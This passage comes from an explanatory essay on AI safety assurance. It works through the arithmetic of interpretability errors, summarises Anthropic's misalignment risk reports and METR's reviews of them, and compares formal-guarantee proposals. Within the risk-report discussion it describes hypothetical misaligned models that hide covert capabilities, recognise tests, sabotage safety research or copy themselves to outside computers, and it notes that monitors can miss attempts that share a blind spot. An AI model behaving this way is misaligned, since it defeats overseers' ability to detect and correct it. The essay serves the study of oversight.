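0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about 0.003%. For a 95% chance of reading all 100 correctly, they would need to be right about 99.95% of the time on each item.

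Few purposes require a perfect reading. At the same 90% accuracy, readers would make about 10 mistakes in 100 items on average, with a 96% chance of making no more than 15. If a plan depends on only three of the items, the chance of reading all three correctly is 73% (0.9³). For someone looking for new ideas to test, 90 good readings out of 100 would be excellent.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. One false assumption can spoil many readings at once, as it did for the first linear probes of the Othello board. To see the effect, suppose there is an 80% chance that the readers' method is sound, in which case they are right about 99% of items. Otherwise they are right about only 54%. Their average accuracy is still 90%:

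0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90

When errors are shared, the chance of a perfect reading rises to about 29% (0.8 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). But the chance of more than 15 mistakes also rises, from 4% to about 20%, because an unsound method gets nearly half the items wrong. Shared errors are also harder to notice, since readings that rest on the same false assumption may fit together well.

If readers searching for one hidden aim cover 60% of the model and would recognise the aim 90% of the time when they reach it, they will find it 54% of the time. Even perfect recognition would raise that only to 60%, so readers who want to rule out a hidden aim have to cover more of the model.

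### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies already have to make this kind of argument about whole models that they can't fully read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models as of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that people didn't intend. It describes eight ways such harm might happen, including sabotage of safety research and a model copying itself to outside computers.

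The argument's first claim is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Many later claims rely on it, because a lack of evidence of misbehaviour is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges that models might be better at hiding things, and might recognise that they are being tested more often, than it believes.

Part of the case doesn't depend on interpreting the models. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many would happen where the company monitors its models, and that staff would detect at least one and act on it. Repeated attempts make detection more likely. If monitors have a 30% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, they have about a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if all the attempts fall into the same blind spot,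 the monitors may catch none. Repetition also doesn't help against irreversible harm from a single successful attempt, which the report treats separately.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

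Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

The reviewers' main reason won't hold for long as models become more capable. The chance of harm can be estimated as the chance that a model has a harmful aim multiplied by the chance that it could carry the aim out. If the first were 10% and the second 1 in 1,000, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. If a more capable model had the same 10% chance of a harmful aim but would succeed half the time, the risk would be 1 in 20. Overseers would then have to reduce the chance of a harmful aim from 10% to 0.02% to bring the risk back to 1 in 10,000.

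METR's other reviews suggest that this change is under way. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, relying on the models' limited capabilities and on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's next report, in February 2026, argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such automation.

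### Guarantees and partial evidence

Some researchers want much stronger assurance than the human level could provide. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose adding three components to AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

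The last condition carries most of the weight. If the proof limits the chance of harm to ε according to the world model, and the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most δ, then

real chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

A proof that the chance of harm is one in a million gives little assurance if δ is 1%, because the real risk could then be about 1 in 100. The proposal therefore needs a world model that people can inspect assumption by assumption. Nobody could inspect their own concepts of a friend or a city this way, so a model only as readable as a human one would not meet the requirement.

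Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proving something about a model of the world doesn't prove it about the world, and that nobody can model things like human bodies precisely enough for strong guarantees. This objection is strongest for open-ended systems. In a narrow setting such as a power grid, engineers can measure the model's error and keep δ small.

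*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a less strict proposal, closer to Ruthenis's. Its "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. A world model would generate theories to explain data, a second part would answer questions, and both would include uncertainty estimates in their output. Readers could then tolerate some false theories, as long as the system gave them little weight.

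By contrast, Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello research, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no available method is likely to give high confidence that a model isn't deceiving people. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. That approach fits what developers can do today much better than the guarantee does. It also requires less of interpretability than the human-level standard, since a tool that explains only part of a model can still add evidence.

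The limits of this approach depend on whether the defences fail independently. The overseers in the earlier example must reduce the chance of a harmful aim from 10% to 0.02%. If each test would catch half of all harmful aims, independently of the others, ten clean results would be enough. But if 1 in 100 harmful aims would escape every test, the chance could never fall below about 0.1%, five times the target, however many similar tests they added. To do better, they would need a test that fails for different reasons, and to design one they would have to understand how the model represents its aims well enough to identify what their existing tests miss.
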